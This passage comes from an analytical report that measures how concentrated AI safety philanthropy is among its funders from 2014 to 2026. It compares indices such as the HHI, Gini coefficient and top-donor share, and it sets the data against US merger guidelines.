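| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 1.8% | 0.0003 |
| Manifund | 6 | 1.1% | 0.0001 |
| LTFF | 1.2 | 0.2% | 0.0000 |
| Total | 566.2 | 100% | 0.5408 |

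### The formulas

Let *n* be the number of funders and *s*₁, *s*₂, … *s*ₙ their shares as fractions, from largest to smallest.

The top-donor share is *s*₁, or 72%. It can be calculated from just the largest funder's total and the field's total, even when nobody knows how the rest is divided, but it doesn't reflect that division.

The top-four share is *s*₁ + *s*₂ + *s*₃ + *s*₄, or 94%. Nearly all the money came through four organisations, but the share would be the same if each had given $133.5 million. The US Department of Justice made this point in its 1992 merger guidelines and favoured the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) because it reflects both the split among the top four and the make-up of the rest.

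The HHI is the sum of the squared shares:

HHI = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ².

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) for 2025 is 0.54, or 5,408 when shares are expressed as percentages. This means that two of the year's dollars picked at random would have a 54% chance of coming from the same funder. If the four largest funders had equal shares, the HHI would be only 0.22. Squaring each funder's share gives large funders most of the weight, and Coefficient Giving's squared share makes up 96% of the total.

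The effective number of funders is 1 / HHI, or 1.85, so the field was as concentrated as one with 1.85 funders of equal size. The US Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024) gives the example of four firms with shares of 30%, 30%, 20% and 20%. Their HHI is 2,600, or 0.26 when shares are written as fractions, so they count as 3.8 equal firms.

When one funder supplies more than half of the money, the HHI must lie between *s*₁² and *s*₁² + (1 − *s*₁)², where *s*₁ is that funder's share. A top share of 72% therefore puts the HHI between 0.52 and 0.60, and the effective number of funders between 1.7 and 1.9, however the rest is divided. In this case, the HHI adds little to the top funder's share. If the largest funder supplied only 30%, the effective number could be anything from 3.6 to 11, and the HHI would be much more informative.

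Shannon entropy measures how hard it is to guess which funder a random dollar came from:

*H* = −(*s*₁ ln *s*₁ + *s*₂ ln *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ ln *s*ₙ).

Entropy is zero when there is only one funder and reaches ln *n*, or 2.08 for eight funders, when all give the same amount. The 2025 value is 1.03. Raising *e* to that power gives an effective number of 2.8, which is higher than the earlier effective number of 1.85 because entropy gives smaller funders more weight. Longview's $60 million contributes slightly more to the entropy than Coefficient Giving's $409 million does (0.238 compared with 0.235). This is a drawback here because the smaller funders' figures are the least reliable.

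The Gini coefficient compares every funder with every other. In the form given in *Bittensor Protocol* (2025), an analysis of a decentralised AI network, it is

*G* = Σᵢ Σⱼ |*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ| / (2*n*²*x̄*),

where *x*ᵢ is the amount funder *i* gave and *x̄* is the average amount. It is zero when everyone on the list gave the same amount and approaches 1 when one of many gave almost everything. For 2025 it is 0.71.

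The next table repeats the calculations with Coefficient Giving's own figure of $351 million in place of Manifund's $409 million.

| Index | With $409 million | With $351 million |
|---|---|---|
| Top-donor share | 72% | 69% |
| Top-four share | 94% | 94% |
| HHI | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Effective number of funders | 1.85 | 2.00 |
| Shannon entropy | 1.03 | 1.11 |
| Effective number from entropy | 2.8 | 3.0 |
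| Gini coefficient | 0.71 | 0.69 |

Smaller revisions to the data barely change the HHI. An earlier version of Manifund's table listed $400 million for Coefficient Giving and $10 million for AISTOF, and using those figures raises the HHI only from 0.541 to 0.544.

### Why the Gini coefficient misleads

The Gini coefficient measures inequality among the funders on a list, and it depends heavily on how many small funders the list includes. The table below gives the coefficient for the four largest funders, for all eight, and for all eight plus a hundred imaginary donors who gave $10,000 each, only $1 million in total.

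| Funders included | Top-donor share | HHI | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest 4 | 77% | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| All 8 | 72% | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| 8 plus 100 small donors | 72% | 0.54 | 0.98 |

Adding small donors makes the field slightly less dependent on its largest funder but raises the Gini coefficient almost to its maximum. Manifund's Trace database lists more than 800 funders, so a Gini coefficient computed from it would be much higher than one computed from the eight-row table, even if the two sources agreed about every large funder. A series that mixed such sources, or whose records of small donors improved over time, would show concentration rising when only the record-keeping had changed.

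Part of the problem is that the highest possible value for *n* funders is 1 − 1/*n*, or 0.75 for four and 0.875 for eight. Dividing by that maximum helps only a little, because the three results become 0.73, 0.81 and 0.99.

The Gini coefficient also doesn't distinguish a field with few funders from one with many. It is zero whether a field has two funders giving equal amounts or two hundred. It is also zero for a single funder, because there are no other funders to compare it with.

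Two distributions of funding can have similar Gini coefficients but very different HHIs. *National Institutes of Health funding to neurosurgery departments, FY2015–FY2025* (Lawson McLean, Kahr and Senft, 2026) measured how evenly NIH money was spread over the departments that received it. The Gini coefficient stayed between 0.54 and 0.58, which is about the value for the four largest AI safety funders. But the HHI was only 408–651 on the 10,000-point scale, equivalent to 15–25 equal departments, while the four AI safety funders are equivalent to 1.6 equal funders. The study uses top shares and the HHI as its main measures and the Gini coefficient as a supplement.

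The Gini coefficient is better suited to a complete list of grants from one source. *Funding shapes the anatomy of scientific research* (2015) applied it to three decades of grants from EPSRC, Britain's main funder of engineering and physical science, and found that inequality among researchers and institutions had grown. Over 90% of the money went to the top 20% of institutions. Even with a complete list, the result describes only those who won a grant.

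### Money from unknown funders

The total should include small firms' money, because leaving it out makes every other share too high. The 1992 guidelines say that missing information about small firms "is not critical" because these firms barely affect the HHI, but that is true only of their squared shares.

Suppose that a fraction *u* of all the money comes from unidentified funders, and let *K* be the HHI of the identified ones alone. The HHI for the whole field is then

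- (1 − *u*)²*K* if the unidentified money comes from very many small funders
- (1 − *u*)²*K* + *u*² if it all comes from one new funder
- (1 − *u*)²*K* + *u*² + 2*s*₁*u* if it all comes from the largest funder, where *s*₁ is that funder's share of the enlarged total before receiving credit for the unidentified money.

The first formula always gives the lower bound. The second gives the upper bound only if none of the unidentified money came from a funder already on the list. Otherwise the third gives the upper bound. If only the largest funder can be ruled out as a source of the unidentified money, the upper bound is the third formula with the second-largest funder's share in place of *s*₁. For $200 million of unidentified money, that gives 0.40.

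| Unidentified money, $ million | HHI: very many funders | HHI: one new funder | HHI: the largest funder | Top-donor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 72% |
| 50 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 66–74% |
| 100 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 61–76% |
| 200 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 53–79% |

For 2025, $50 million is a reasonable guess. The Astralis Foundation may have given about $30 million and the Future of Life Institute gave at least $7 million, which would leave about $13 million for everyone else. At that size, whether the money came from one new funder or hundreds has almost no effect on the index, but whether it came from the largest funder matters much more. A donor could therefore stay anonymous as long as someone can confirm that they are not the largest donor under another name.

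### Where the HHI comes from

The economist Albert Hirschman proposed a version of the index in 1945 that took the square root of the sum. Orris Herfindahl used the version without the root in a 1950 dissertation on the American steel industry. American regulators added it to their merger guidelines in 1982 to help decide which mergers to challenge.

Under *Guideline 1* of the US Department of Justice's 2023 merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated when its HHI is above 1,800. Regulators presume that a merger is illegal if it raises the index by more than 100 points and either leaves it above 1,800 or gives the merged firm over 30% of the market. The companies can rebut either presumption. The 1,800 threshold dates from 1982; regulators raised it in 2010 and restored it in 2023. According to Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026), the 2023 guidelines still shape how regulators review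 mergers.

When two firms with shares *a* and *b* merge, the HHI rises by 2*ab*. The same formula shows how much it matters whether two funders are independent. If Longview always followed Coefficient Giving's judgement, counting the two as one would add 2 × 0.722 × 0.106, or 0.15, and raise the HHI from 0.54 to 0.69. Counting Manifund as part of Coefficient Giving would add only 0.015. An analyst with limited time should check only whether the second and third largest funders are independent of the largest.

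### Do the merger thresholds apply to donations?

The 2025 list of AI safety funders has an HHI of 5,408, three times the level that regulators call highly concentrated. We learn little about the largest funder, Coefficient Giving, from the fact that the list exceeds that level, because it would do so whatever amount Coefficient Giving had given. Without Coefficient Giving, the other seven funders would have an HHI of 2,463. The lowest possible HHI, reached if Coefficient Giving had given $39 million, is 1,976.

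The thresholds were also designed to judge the effect of a merger, and regulators don't treat a high HHI as illegal in itself. Among donors, the index usually rises because somebody gave more. If Coefficient Giving had given only $168 million in 2025, the amount it reports committing in 2024, the HHI would have been 0.32 instead of 0.54, and the field would have had $241 million less. A dominant seller can profit by restricting supply and raising the price, but a donor has no price to raise and doesn't profit in this way by giving less.

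AI safety funding most resembles a market with few buyers, in which grantmakers are like employers and research groups are like job seekers. The US Department of Justice's *Guideline 10* applies the same tools to mergers between buyers. It adds that concerns may arise at lower levels of concentration in labour markets, because employers and workers must each want the other and changing jobs is hard. Both conditions hold for grants, since a group needs a funder that likes its particular work and finding a new one can take months. If the comparison is sound, it suggests a threshold below 1,800 for donations.

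The way regulators judge an employer's power suggests a better test than any concentration threshold. They often examine whether the employer could cut wages or worsen conditions without workers quitting. For AI safety funding, the equivalent is whether a group could find money elsewhere if a funder cut its grant or attached unwelcome conditions. The answer will differ between a university laboratory that can apply to government programmes and a small policy group that cannot, even though they are in the same field and so share the same HHI.

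The HHI works well for comparing years, but labels such as "highly concentrated" should not be used in a series on donations, since none of the thresholds behind them comes from evidence about donors. Even for companies, the Department of Justice warned in 1992 that its HHI thresholds suggest more precision than the evidence allows.

### Published uses on aid and research funding

Researchers who study foreign aid often use the HHI, but many of them worry about low values. Wood and Nicholls (2021), in *Aid fragmentation and volatility in the Pacific*, calculated how concentrated each country's donors were. The median was 0.15 in Africa and 0.44 in the Pacific, and they ranked Africa worst because a government that deals with many small donors spends more time on administration. By that standard, the 0.54 for AI safety would look good. But an aid recipient may have to deal with every donor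 that approaches it, while an AI safety group can choose where to apply, so extra funders probably create less administrative work for it.

Wood and Nicholls did not use the HHI to count projects, because it changes too little once there are hundreds or thousands of units. Going from 500 equal projects to 1,000 lowers it only from 0.002 to 0.001. AI safety funding has far fewer units than that.

*An analysis of humanitarian and health aid harmonisation over a decade* (Alkhalil, Ekzayez and colleagues, 2024) applied merger thresholds directly to donors. It classed aid to Syria as fragmented when the index was below 1,500 and highly concentrated when it was above 2,500. Regulators used those cut-offs between 2010 and 2023, so the labels would change under the current ones. The data also have a familiar gap, because China, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and some private funders don't report to the database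 the study used.

A top share is the simplest choice. *Donor funding health policy and systems research in low- and middle-income countries* used one for a field of roughly similar size, where commitments averaged $434 million a year from 2010 to 2014. The ten largest donors supplied 93% of the money over the full study period, which began in 2000. American government agencies and the Global Fund, which pays for work on AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, supplied about half. The study concluded that the field could suffer if a few donors changed their priorities. A top-ten share would not be useful for the 2025 list above, because the list has only eight rows and the share would always be 100%.

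*Trends In The Alignment And Harmonization*, a study of aid for maternal and child health, combined the HHI with the Theil index, which equals ln *n* minus the Shannon entropy. The Theil index shares the Gini coefficient's weakness, rising from 1.05 for the eight funders here to 3.63 when the hundred imaginary donors are added. The study's three-year averages are more worth copying because they keep a single large grant from dominating the result.

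### What to report

Three numbers are enough for each year: the top-donor share, the effective number of funders, and the percentage of money whose source is unknown. The HHI can go in the data file, since anyone can recover it from the effective number. The top-four share is optional, and the Gini coefficient and entropy aren't worth including. For years with very poor records, a count of funders that gave at least 5% of the total (four in 2025) is a reasonable substitute. The 2023 merger guidelines allow a similar count of significant competitors where shares are hard to measure.

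The first two numbers need ranges, and the assumptions behind each range should be visible.

| Assumption for 2025 | Top-donor share | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Manifund's table as it stands | 72% | 1.85 |
| $351 million for Coefficient Giving | 69% | 2.0 |
| $50 million more from other funders | 66% | 2.2 |
| Both of these changes | 63% | 2.4 |
| $50 million more from Coefficient Giving | 74% | 1.75 |
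| $82 million of Coefficient Giving's money credited to outside donors | 58% | 2.7–2.8 |

Counted by grantmaker, the top share in 2025 is therefore 72% (range 63–74%), and the effective number is 1.85 (range 1.75–2.4). The last row counts by donor, so it belongs in a separate series. It also uses a guess about outside donors that is probably too high, so the true figures by donor are likely closer to the first row.

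A three-year figure is useful alongside the annual one because one very large grant can change a single year's result. The 1992 guidelines likewise allow a longer period when sales are large and infrequent. The shares should be computed from each funder's three-year total, so that years with less funding count less. The three-year figure should not replace the annual series, because it can hide dependence on a single donor. If two donors took turns funding the whole field with equal amounts, the HHI would be 1 every year but only 0.5 over two years.

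## The shares from 2014 to 2022

Open Philanthropy supplied roughly 75–82% of the AI safety funding recorded from 2017 to 2021. This five-year share is more reliable than the share for almost any single year in the period, because the field was so small that one gift could exceed all other funding that year. As before, all the money Open Philanthropy directed counts as one donor's. The totals exclude what companies spent on their own researchers.

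### From organisations to donors, 2014–2016

The series starts with Farquhar's estimates for AI Impacts, which put spending at $1.75 million in 2014, $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016, with a forecast of $10.5 million for 2017. Because these figures show what organisations spent, an analyst who wants donors' shares has to exclude company researchers, find out who funded each remaining organisation, and decide whether to count a gift in the year it was made or the year it paid for work. Farquhar estimated the cost of company researchers at about $300,000 each, so excluding them lowers the totals by roughly $0.7 million for 2015, $1.6 million for 2016 and $2.1 million for 2017.

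In 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) spent about $0.95 million and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute about $0.80 million. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, name the investor Peter Thiel as MIRI's lead donor around the time DeepMind was founded in 2010, but give no amount. If Thiel had paid for all of MIRI's work in 2014 and none of the Oxford institute's, his share of the combined total of about $1.75 million would have been 54%. His share could easily have been far lower, so there is no usable top-donor share for 2014.

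In 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which awarded grants to more than 30 projects, including one at Carnegie Mellon on explaining complex AI systems and one at Oxford on a code of ethics for AI researchers. Farquhar estimates that these projects spent $1.75 million in 2016, or 37% of their awards, which implies total awards of about $4.7 million. The strategy centre that Musk and Open Philanthropy funded through FLI adds at least $1.1 million. MIRI and the Oxford institute spent another $2.45 million in 2015, which the table below uses as a proxy for other donors' gifts.

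| When Musk's money counts | Musk in 2015, $ million | Total, $ million | Musk's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| When Musk gave it | 10 | 12.5 | 80% |
| When FLI awarded it | 4.7–5.9 | 8.3 | 57–71% |
| When grantees spent it | at most 0.13 | 2.6 | at most 5% |

The middle row follows the rule adopted earlier for gifts to grantmakers. Its range assumes that Open Philanthropy contributed no more than the cost of the strategy centre.

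Farquhar's data for 2016 can only be used to calculate a share of spending. FLI's grantees and the strategy centre spent about $2.25 million of the $5.0 million total, excluding companies. Musk's share was therefore 45%, or 35% if Open Philanthropy paid for the whole centre.

### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

Open Philanthropy made its first grant on long-term risks in 2015, according to *Historical EA funding data*. In March 2017 it recommended $30 million for OpenAI, then a nonprofit, at $10 million a year for three years. *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (Hoffman, 2017) reports that this was more than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined.

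It is debatable how much of the grant was AI safety funding. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed general support instead. Open Philanthropy (2017) acknowledged that most of OpenAI's work was on advancing AI research. It expected the grant's main benefit to come from the partnership, which gave its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, a seat on OpenAI's board. Farquhar estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of 0.5 to 1.5 full-time safety researchers, which at $300,000 each is at most $450,000 a year.

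The next table shows how the 2017 share changes with the treatment of this grant. The only other Open Philanthropy money it includes is the $3.75 million over three years reported in Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*. The figure for other donors is $6.4 million, which is Farquhar's forecast excluding companies and the grants FLI had already awarded. Some of that $6.4 million probably also came from Open Philanthropy.

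| Treatment of the OpenAI grant | Open Philanthropy, $ million | Total, $ million | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count all of it in 2017 | 33.75 | 40.15 | 84% |
| Count one year of it, and of MIRI's grant | 11.25 | 17.65 | 64% |
| Count only the cost of OpenAI's safety staff | 4.2 | 10.6 | 40% |
| Leave it out | 3.75 | 10.15 | 37% |

The 84% is fairly stable, since another $10 million of AI safety grants from Open Philanthropy that year would raise it only to 87%. The 37% is much less reliable, because the same $10 million would raise it to 68%. The table is therefore better evidence that OpenAI dominated the year than of how much everyone else depended on Open Philanthropy.

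The series should include the share both with and without the grant. The share with the grant shows how much of the money spent on AI risk came from one donor. The share without it is better for judging how far safety groups relied on that donor, since few of them could have competed for a grant to a large AI laboratory.

### Open Philanthropy's total for 2015–2021

Open Philanthropy's downloadable database is a poor source for these years. Grilo (2022), in *Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, found only three grants labelled as AI risk in the download, compared with 107 on the website. Using the website's labels, Grilo fitted a straight line to the annual totals for 2015–2021 in 2020 prices. The line rises by $9.34 million a year and reaches $105 million in 2025 after allowing for inflation of 1.75% a year.

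These results are enough to recover the seven-year total. Without the inflation allowance, the 2025 figure is about $96 million. A fitted line always passes through the average of its data, which here falls in 2018, seven years earlier. The average year was therefore

96 − 7 × 9.34 ≈ $31 million,

and the seven years add up to about $216 million.

Other records support this. Open Philanthropy's itemised AI grants for 2022 total about $74 million, and McAleese reports $46 million for 2023. Adding these to the $216 million gives $336 million, which matches McAleese's total for Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants. The exact match is partly luck, because Grilo adjusted for inflation and McAleese apparently did not.

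Annual grant totals varied widely around the trend. The standard error Grilo reports for the slope implies that a typical year's total was about $26 million above or below the trend line, nearly as much as the average annual total. The trend is therefore too imprecise to estimate the total for a missing year.

### Independent totals for 2019 and 2020

Coefficient Giving's *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020* describes a five-year grant to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. The grant was the funder's largest AI recommendation of 2019, but the funder had already included it in its review of 2018. A series that takes one year from the database and the other from the annual reviews could count the grant twice or miss it.

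McAleese cites two outside estimates of funding for the whole field: $40 million in 2019, from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, and $10–50 million in 2020, from the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*. Database sums for the individual years would be the best comparison, but the Georgetown grant makes an average across several years safer. Hoffman's count means Open Philanthropy gave less than $30 million to AI safety before the OpenAI grant. Its total for 2017–2021 was therefore $186–216 million, or $37–43 million a year.

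The 80,000 Hours estimate is in line with this average but only weakly confirms it, because it used Open Philanthropy's own database. It also added guesses for undocumented donors. 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021) describes its figures as extremely rough.

Calculating Open Philanthropy's share for 2019 requires an estimate of what other donors gave. Farquhar's $6.4 million for 2017 is a starting point, and SFF began making grants in 2019. If other donors gave $5–12 million, Open Philanthropy supplied 70–88% of the $40 million. Ord's range for 2020 is too wide to give a useful share. If other donors gave $8 million, Open Philanthropy's share would be 20% at the bottom of the range and 84% at the top.

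SFF's arrival changed the shares little at first. McAleese credits it with $53 million of AI safety grants since 2019, including $30 million in 2023, which leaves at most $23 million for 2019 to 2022.

### The 2021 gifts and the five-year share

Two cryptocurrency gifts to MIRI changed the 2021 share. An anonymous donor gave $15.6 million, and Vitalik Buterin gave $4 million. Buterin also made a much larger gift to FLI, but it counts toward the shares only gradually.

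Four of Open Philanthropy's 2021 grants total $22.9 million: $11 million for the Center for Human-Compatible AI, $9.42 million for Redwood Research, $1.5 million for Stanford, and $1 million for a class of AI fellows. The first three are on Open Philanthropy's list. Its full total for the year was higher, and the average, slope and scatter that Grilo published for seven annual figures limit what it could have been. If Open Philanthropy gave at least $34 million in 2017 and no more than $50 million in 2020 (the top of Ord's range), its 2021 total must have been between about $40 million and $100 million.

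Other donors gave perhaps $30 million in 2021, including the $19.6 million in cryptocurrency for MIRI. On that estimate, Open Philanthropy's share was 57–77%. Counting the separate $25 million cryptocurrency gift to FLI when it was received, as McAleese's chart does, would lower the range to 42–65%.

Adding up the five years removes most of these timing problems. In the next table, the low case uses Farquhar's $6.4 million a year for smaller donors, and the high case uses half of that.

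| 2017–2021, $ million | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | 186 | 216 |
| SFF, from 2019 | 11 | 11 |
| Cryptocurrency gifts to MIRI | 20 | 20 |
| Other donors | 32 | 16 |
| Total | 249 | 263 |
| Open Philanthropy's share | 75% | 82% |

Leaving out the OpenAI grant lowers these shares by only two to four percentage points, but it lowers the 2017 share by 47 points. The amount from other donors is the least reliable input. If it were $64 million, twice the figure in the low case, the share would fall to 66%.

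### The FTX Future Fund

McAleese gives two figures for the FTX Future Fund's AI safety grants before its collapse in November 2022, $20 million and $32 million. They differ mostly because the first covers February to June and the second covers February to August. A reader of *Historical EA funding data* counted 76 grants in the $20 million. A strict definition of AI safety might exclude one of them, $5 million for Ought, a nonprofit building a research assistant on a language model.

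McAleese warns that the $32 million may be too high because FTX may not have paid everything it promised. That figure already excludes the donations that recipients later had to return, which dated from the last three months before FTX filed for bankruptcy. He doesn't estimate the unpaid promises or the returned donations. Readers can't work out either amount from the fund's archived grant list, which shows only what FTX awarded. Recipients' accounts would show what they received and kept.

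Open Philanthropy's AI grants from January to June 2022 came to $42 million, about twice FTX's $20 million, but missing labels in the downloaded data briefly made FTX look like the field's dominant donor. The same reader counted only $1.8 million of AI grants from Open Philanthropy and concluded that FTX had given ten times as much. The compiler replied that the download kept only one label for each grant. One grant of more than $13 million, to MIT, had both an AI label and a broader "Longtermism" label on the website, but only the broader one in the download. FTX had supplied 32% of the two funders' combined money, rather than the 92% implied by the faulty labels.

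Records for 2022 also changed later. Open Philanthropy's AI grants for the year originally totaled $72.3 million. Good Ventures now lists one April award for alignment projects using deep learning at $16.6 million instead of $14.5 million, which raises the total to $74.4 million.

If half of the LTFF's $12 million in payouts went to AI and Open Philanthropy supplied 40% of that half, tracing adds $2.4 million to Open Philanthropy's total and $3.6 million to other donors'. SFF gave roughly $18 million to all causes, perhaps $12 million of it for AI. Every row below uses these same amounts.

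| FTX money counted in 2022 | FTX, $ million | Total, $ million | Open Philanthropy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All grants to August | 32 | 124 | 62% |
| Grants to June only | 20 | 112 | 68% |
| Half of the grants to August | 16 | 108 | 71% |
| None | 0 | 92 | 83% |

The effective number of funders is 2.2 if all of FTX's money is included and 1.4 if none is. Including the smaller donors missing from the table would lower every share. Another $10 million from them would lower the shares by five to eight percentage points.

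The 62% figure is right for a series based on commitments, because FTX had awarded those grants and recipients were planning around them. The 83% figure better describes the funders that remained at the end of the year. The assumption that FTX paid half of the grants is only illustrative, since nobody has published the proportion.

### The yearly series

The table below combines these results. Amounts are commitments unless marked as spending.

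| Year | Total counted, $ million | Largest donor | Share | Next funders | Main source | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1.75 (spending) | Unknown, possibly Thiel | No usable share | Unknown | AI Impacts | None for the share |
| 2015 | 8.3 | Musk | 57–71% | Donors to MIRI and the Oxford institute | AI Impacts | Low |
| 2016 | 5.0 (spending) | Probably Musk | 35–45% | Donors to MIRI and the Oxford institute | AI Impacts | Low |
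| 2017 | 40 | Open Philanthropy | 84%; 37–68% without OpenAI | Smaller donors | Open Philanthropy, AI Impacts | Medium; low without OpenAI |
| 2018 | No estimate | Probably Open Philanthropy | No usable share | Smaller donors | None | None |
| 2019 | 40 | Open Philanthropy | 70–88% | SFF, smaller donors | 80,000 Hours | Low |
| 2020 | 10–50 | Probably Open Philanthropy | No usable share | SFF, smaller donors | Ord | None for the share |
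| 2021 | 70–130 | Open Philanthropy | 57–77% | Anonymous donor to MIRI, SFF, Buterin | Grilo, McAleese | Low |
| 2017–2021 | 249–263 | Open Philanthropy | 75–82% | MIRI's cryptocurrency donors, SFF | Grilo, McAleese | Medium |
| 2022 | 92–124 | Open Philanthropy | 62–83% | FTX, SFF | Itemised grants, McAleese | Medium |

The records support a single figure for only two years, 84% for 2017 (with OpenAI included) and 62% for 2022. Both figures depend on a stated choice about one recipient or one funder. For 2015, 2016, 2019 and 2021, the records support only ranges. A chart should leave gaps at 2014, 2018 and 2020 and show the 2017–2021 share as a horizontal band. A line joining the yearly points would suggest a fall from 2017 to 2021 that the records are too weak to establish.

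## The shares from 2023 to 2026

Coefficient Giving's share of the recorded money probably rose between 2024 and 2025. It will fall to about 54% in 2026 if every funder gives as much as it expects to. The table continues the series by commitment and counts all the money Coefficient Giving directed as coming from one donor.

| Year | Total counted, $ million | Largest funder's share | Effective number of funders | Next funders | Confidence |
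|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 80 | 57%, or 60% after tracing | 2.1 | SFF, LTFF | Low |
| 2024 | 261 | 64% (57–78%) | 2.2 | SFF, Longview | Low |
| 2025 | 573 | 71% (63–74%) | 1.9 | Longview, SFF | Medium |
| 2026 (expected) | 1,852 | 54% (50–71%) | 3.0 | OpenAI Foundation, Longview | Low |

The totals exaggerate the field's growth, because the 2023 row covers three funders and the 2026 row covers thirteen. The 2025 row carries over the earlier result, with the Future of Life Institute's grants included.

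### 2023 and 2024

McAleese's figures for 2023 are $46 million from Open Philanthropy, $30 million from SFF and $4.3 million from the LTFF. SFF's total came closer to the largest funder's that year than in any later year. Open Philanthropy's AI grants had fallen from about $74 million in 2022, while SFF's had more than doubled.

The 57% could be too high or too low. Adding the $9.2 million the Future of Life Institute (FLI) granted would lower it to 51%. But the $46 million comes from a narrow search of Open Philanthropy's database. In 2024, a search of that kind would have found only about $85 million in a full year, half of the $168 million the funder later reported. If the search missed the same proportion in 2023, Open Philanthropy gave about $91 million and its share was 73%.

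For 2024, the share is 57% using the database figure and 78% using the funder's own figure. Both use the January 2025 count for all other funders. That count included only one of SFF's three routes and left out Longview and AISTOF. It also included $22.9 million from a government programme and company-backed funds, which the 2025 list doesn't cover. The next table replaces those entries.

| Funder, 2024 | $ million | Basis |
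|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | 168 | Its own later figure |
| SFF | 41 | Its own chart |
| Longview | 30 | Upper limit: the $60 million of 2025 was more than double |
| FLI | 7.3 | Audited accounts |
| AISTOF | 7 | Upper limit: Trace's lifetime estimate minus 2025 and 2026 |
| LTFF | 5.4 | January 2025 count |
| Manifund and others | 2.5 | January 2025 count |
| Total | 261 | |

This gives Open Philanthropy a 64% share. The total excludes Macroscopic because it has no published figure for 2024. If Macroscopic gave $30 million that year, as it did in 2025, Open Philanthropy's share was 58%.

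Coefficient Giving's share rose from 64% in 2024 to 74% in 2025 when the same funders are compared in both years using Coefficient Giving's own figures. Its commitments doubled, while the other funders' total grew by only a third, from $93 million to $124 million. If $30 million from Macroscopic is added in each year, the share rose from 58% to 69%. The 78% for 2024 and 71% for 2025 suggest that concentration fell, but they don't cover the same funders.

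### Three published claims

Benjamin Todd, who helped to allocate SFF's 2024 round, wrote that year that more than half of philanthropic AI safety funding came from Good Ventures. Good Ventures supplied an estimated 85% of Open Philanthropy's grants across all causes. If it supplied the same share of the 2024 AI grants, it gave $143 million, which is 55% of the total above, or 49% if the total includes Macroscopic. Its share of the AI grants was probably higher than 85%, since much of the outside money went to global health, so Todd was most likely right.

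Todd also guessed that organisations Good Ventures wouldn't fund could reach only about 25% of the available money. That implies a Good Ventures share of around 75%, which is harder to support.

The couple may no longer supply more than half of AI safety funding in 2026. Their share would be 45% if Good Ventures supplies 80% of Coefficient Giving's expected $1 billion, and 56% if it supplies all of it. Both figures include Moskovitz's $29 million through SFF and $5 million through Lightcone Commons.

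Jack Lewars, who advises major donors, argued in 2026 that the world needs several grantmakers of Coefficient Giving's size. He wrote that Coefficient Giving gives at least ten times as much to AI safety as almost any other funder. The table shows how many times more it gave than the next-largest funders.

| Year | Largest rival | Second rival | Third rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | SFF, 1.5 times | LTFF, 11 times | – |
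| 2024 | SFF, 4 times | Longview, at least 6 times | FLI, 23 times |
| 2025 | Longview, 7 times | SFF, 12 times | Macroscopic, 14 times |
| 2026 (expected) | OpenAI Foundation, 4 times | Longview, 5 times | Macroscopic and Astralis, 10 times each |

Lewars's claim fits 2025 well, except for Longview. For 2026, the claim depends on two rounded forecasts that put the ratio at exactly ten.

The grant records are harder to reconcile with Coefficient Giving's estimate that climate philanthropy was about 20 times as large as AI safety philanthropy in 2024. With climate philanthropy at $9–15 billion, that ratio implies $450–750 million for AI safety, at least $160 million more than the records support, even with Macroscopic included. Using the AI safety totals above, climate philanthropy was 31 to 57 times as large.

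Several explanations are possible:

- The estimate may cover more kinds of work. The $168 million apparently leaves out policy grants, for example.
- Coefficient Giving may know about private giving that appears in no list, such as grants by the donors it advises.
- The ratio may be a loose one based on the bottom of the climate range, which would make the AI safety total about $450 million.
- The estimate may reflect the field's size when Coefficient Giving published it, in October 2025. The total for 2025 is $573 million, well within the implied range.

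Coefficient Giving could plausibly have provided most of the funding only if the field's total was near the bottom of the estimated range. In a $450 million field, it would have needed to give just over $225 million, $57 million more than it reported for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding. Policy grants could plausibly account for most of that difference. In a $750 million field, it would have needed to give $375 million, 56% of its estimated giving to all causes that year. The series doesn't use the higher totals because no itemised list supports them.

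### What funders expect to give in 2026

The 2026 total relies mostly on forecasts. The next table compares the expected figures Manifund compiled to the grants funders had published by 1 November. It includes the GTR AI Safety Fund, which the German investor Jan Beckers launched in September.

| Funder | Expected, $ million | Published, $ million | Basis of the expected figure |
|---|---|---|---|
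| Coefficient Giving | 1,000 | 527 | Its own forecast |
| OpenAI Foundation | 250 | 0 | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview | 200 | No total | Target on a hiring page, since removed |
| Macroscopic | 100 | No total | "Up to" $100 million, for all its causes |
| Astralis | 100 | No total | Plan in a job advertisement |
| SFF | 64 | 63 | Main round |
| Lightcone Commons | 45 | No total | Its own forecast |
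| AISTOF | 40 | 3 | Private communications |
| Schmidt Sciences | 20 | No total | Manifund's estimate |
| BlueDot | 11 | 9 | Running total, extended to December |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | 10 | No total | €50 million pledged over three to seven years |
| Manifund | 8 | 7 | Running total, extended to December |
| LTFF and its successor | 4 | 1.5 | Manifund's estimate |
| Total | 1,852 | | |

On the expected figures, Coefficient Giving accounts for 54% of the money, and the HHI is 0.33. Coefficient Giving's $527 million of published grants includes the three announced grants missing from its fund pages. AISTOF's $3 million went through Manifund, so it is counted only in Manifund's $7 million. Published grants then total $608 million, of which Coefficient Giving made 87%. That share is misleading because several other funders publish no totals. But two-thirds of the expected $1.85 billion had not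 appeared in published grants by the start of November.

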